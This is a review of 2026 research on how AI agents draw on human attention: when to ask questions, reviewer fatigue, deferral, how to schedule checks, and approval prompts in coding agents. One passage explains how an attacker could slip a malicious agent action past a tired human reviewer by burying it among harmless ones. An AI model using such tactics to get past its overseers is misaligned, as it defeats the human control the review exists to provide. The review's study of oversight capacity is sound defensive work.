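*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. In its running example, each agent handles a purchase for the same manager and lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. If a search succeeds before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question.

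Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the requirement, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q(k)* = *p* · *α* · (1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p* · (1 − *α*)ᵏ]

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

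Each period of delay costs *w*, each search *c* and each answer *η*, and there is a separate fee for notifying the manager. If *a* is the chance that the manager is available in a given period, an agent with no other work and a question already waiting should search again when

*q(k)* · (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

If a search succeeds, the manager doesn't have to answer and the task avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods. With *w* = *η* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times. It should ask the manager immediately if the notification fee is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the fee is 8.

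### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can lead an agent to ask its question sooner, even though it has something useful to do in the meantime. The table uses the same prices, a notification fee of 1, a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search that always finds the answer if it is there. The top row follows from their model, and the bottom row gives their own figures.

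| Agent's other work | Expected cost if it searches first | Expected cost if it asks at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent that still has work to do can continue while the manager answers, so asking causes no extra delay. Searching first would use a period in which the agent could have worked. But the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% if the agent asks immediately.

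This result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent with one unit of work would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Withdrawal therefore lowers the total cost, but only by 0.05 units, and the manager answers 50% more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention. However, if other agents are waiting, the extra answers delay them too.

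### No fixed order of priority

The best question to answer next depends on which other tasks are waiting, so no way of scoring each question by how urgent its task is and how likely a search is to succeed will always put the best one first. In Wang and colleagues' example, the manager is always available and the agents have no other work.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
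|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the manager should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for answering A first, even though A and B are unchanged. A will probably find its own answer while the manager deals with B, which leaves the manager free for C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting.

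Solving the problem exactly for all tasks together becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves it exactly for each task alone and for each pair. The "pairwise price of shared attention" is how much more a pair costs when both tasks share one person than when each has its own. If two tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1, no search can help and the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The policy estimates future costs by adding the single-task costs and the pairwise prices, and in each period it chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total.

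In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. Its costs were also well below those of three common rules:

- 18% below always asking, with the most urgent task first
- 29% below searching once and asking if that fails
- 31% below always asking in random order

Most of this saving comes from each agent weighing its own options well, rather than from coordination. A policy that did this but ignored the other agents was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, but 21% above it in the worst case. Coordination matters more in larger groups. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy cost 12.1% less than the policy that ignored the other agents.

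In another experiment, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a script playing the manager. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies when the manager was always available and searching was expensive. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring the other agents. That average comes from only ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. The model's prediction of a 9.4% saving makes the result more credible.

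These results assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that the system knows the relevant probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested 144 of the cases with wrong probabilities. The average gap to the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but in one case the gap was 10.26%. When the system underestimated the manager's availability, the policy that ignored the other agents did slightly better.

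The manager in this model also answers the fiftieth question as accurately as the first. If people's answers get less accurate as requests accumulate, a request can cause mistakes on later ones as well as delays.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied this possibility with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. One person labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Software scored the actions for risk and escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. If the reviewer has already handled *n* actions and can handle *C* before tiring, the chance of judging the next one correctly is

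max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 actions, 60% after 45 and 20% after 65. Dangerous actions get through without review if the system escalates too little, or because the reviewer is tired if it escalates too much.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
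|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula also shows when another review does more harm than good. Once the reviewer has started to tire, each review makes every later one 2 percentage points less reliable. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, one more review causes the reviewer to miss another 0.2 of them on average. That review is therefore worthwhile only if the action being reviewed has at least a 20% chance of being dangerous. A review at the end of the session does no such harm because no others follow it.

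An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with *C* = 25, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26% of routine actions always stopped the malicious one until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan says that the best escalation rate falls below 100% because of the fatigue formula, which is assumed and not based on observations of real reviewers. The labels are also debatable, since three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on them. Even at the best escalation rate, at least 22% of the dangerous actions got through because the software didn't escalate them or the tired reviewer approved them. Better risk scores and enough reviewers are therefore still necessary, even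 when the rate is set well.

### Deferral that allows for fatigue

In the work on expert drift described earlier, a person's accuracy could change with a case's position in the sequence. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead makes accuracy depend on how many cases the system has passed to that person. Each deferral therefore affects later ones, and the system may do better to save the person for harder cases.

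Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines. After the peak, accuracy following *n* deferred cases is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

where *m* marks the middle of the decline and *k* its steepness. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy is about 92% after 20 deferrals, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. The system, called FALCON, sees the current image and the number of cases deferred so far. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final decision and limits on the person's share of the work.

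The researchers tested FALCON on everyday photographs, slides of colon tissue, photographs labelled by emotion, and microscope images of mouse bone. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best competing method on each dataset. On the everyday photographs, its advantage was larger when the expert tired faster. When each method had trained on the relevant fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

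To make one test more realistic, Zhang and colleagues based the expert's decline on a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods, but this test used the colon slides instead of mammograms, and the expert was still simulated. The fatigue model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the expert doesn't recover during a session, although a short break might help a real radiologist more than a better deferral rule.

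### Spacing a few checks over a long task

A person supervising several long tasks can check each one only a few times. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) works out when to make those checks. In its model, an agent produces a document or program in stages, and its expected error grows with each stage since the last check. Each check removes a fixed share of the error in the work done since the previous one. Later checks take more effort because the person has more to read.

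If reading took no effort, the best gaps between checks would be almost equal. When it does, the gaps should never get shorter as the task goes on. If reading takes enough effort, all the checks should come at the start.

In a hypothetical report with ten sections and three checks, each check halves the error. The first section after a check adds 1 unit of error, the second adds 2, and so on. If reading adds nothing to the total, Luo and Ding's method places the checks after sections 3, 6 and 9. If reading each section adds 0.6 units, it places them after sections 1, 4 and 8, for a total of 19.3 units. Checks after sections 3, 6 and 9 would then bring the total to 20.8, but checks after sections 2, 5 and 8 would bring it to only 19.5. In this example, a roughly even schedule that starts a little early is nearly as good as the optimum.

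Luo and Ding report that the principle also held in experiments on writing literature reviews and building web pages. A language model gave the feedback in the writing experiment, so that test couldn't show how a tired person would respond. The theory also assumes that error grows the same way after every check. If the ninth stage deletes a database, a fixed trigger should require a check there even if the schedule doesn't. And if one person starts several agents at once, their early checks will arrive together, so it may help to stagger the starts.

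### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide the best field data on people who receive many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

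A better test is to plant a dangerous command and count how many people catch it, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so adding the human check would have raised the share caught by 0.6 percentage points.

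The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that scrutiny declines with volume. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so differences between short and long sessions may explain part of the fall. The testers were also not working on their own code and had less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in showing that the classifier does better than people.

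*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviews were by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects a longer queue rather than more careful reading.

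Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and all four of the main agents received updates during the study. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, but the agents' code may still have improved. The researchers didn't measure that code's quality directly, so although their data show that scrutiny fell, they can't establish whether it fell too far.

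### What developers changed

Many users have found their own ways to avoid prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. In 31 reports, some of which were also among those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

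Anthropic responded by having Claude Code ask less often. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and shell command. In March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced a mode in which a classifier checks each action instead. It made this the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

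Other developers have their agents ask for approval of larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin requests one review of its plan and another of the finished code. Anthropic's data offer some support for this approach, since users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. People may read plans more carefully, or they may just disagree with them more often. Testing whether users catch mistakes planted in plans would help distinguish these explanations.

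Some proposed systems would use a user's past approvals to learn which actions to allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals could remove the prompts the user most needed to read.

Removing prompts may also shift work to the people who review finished code. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted Claude Code's automatic mode, people who use the mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those users may already have been more productive, but if the mode caused the increase, reviewers will have more to read.
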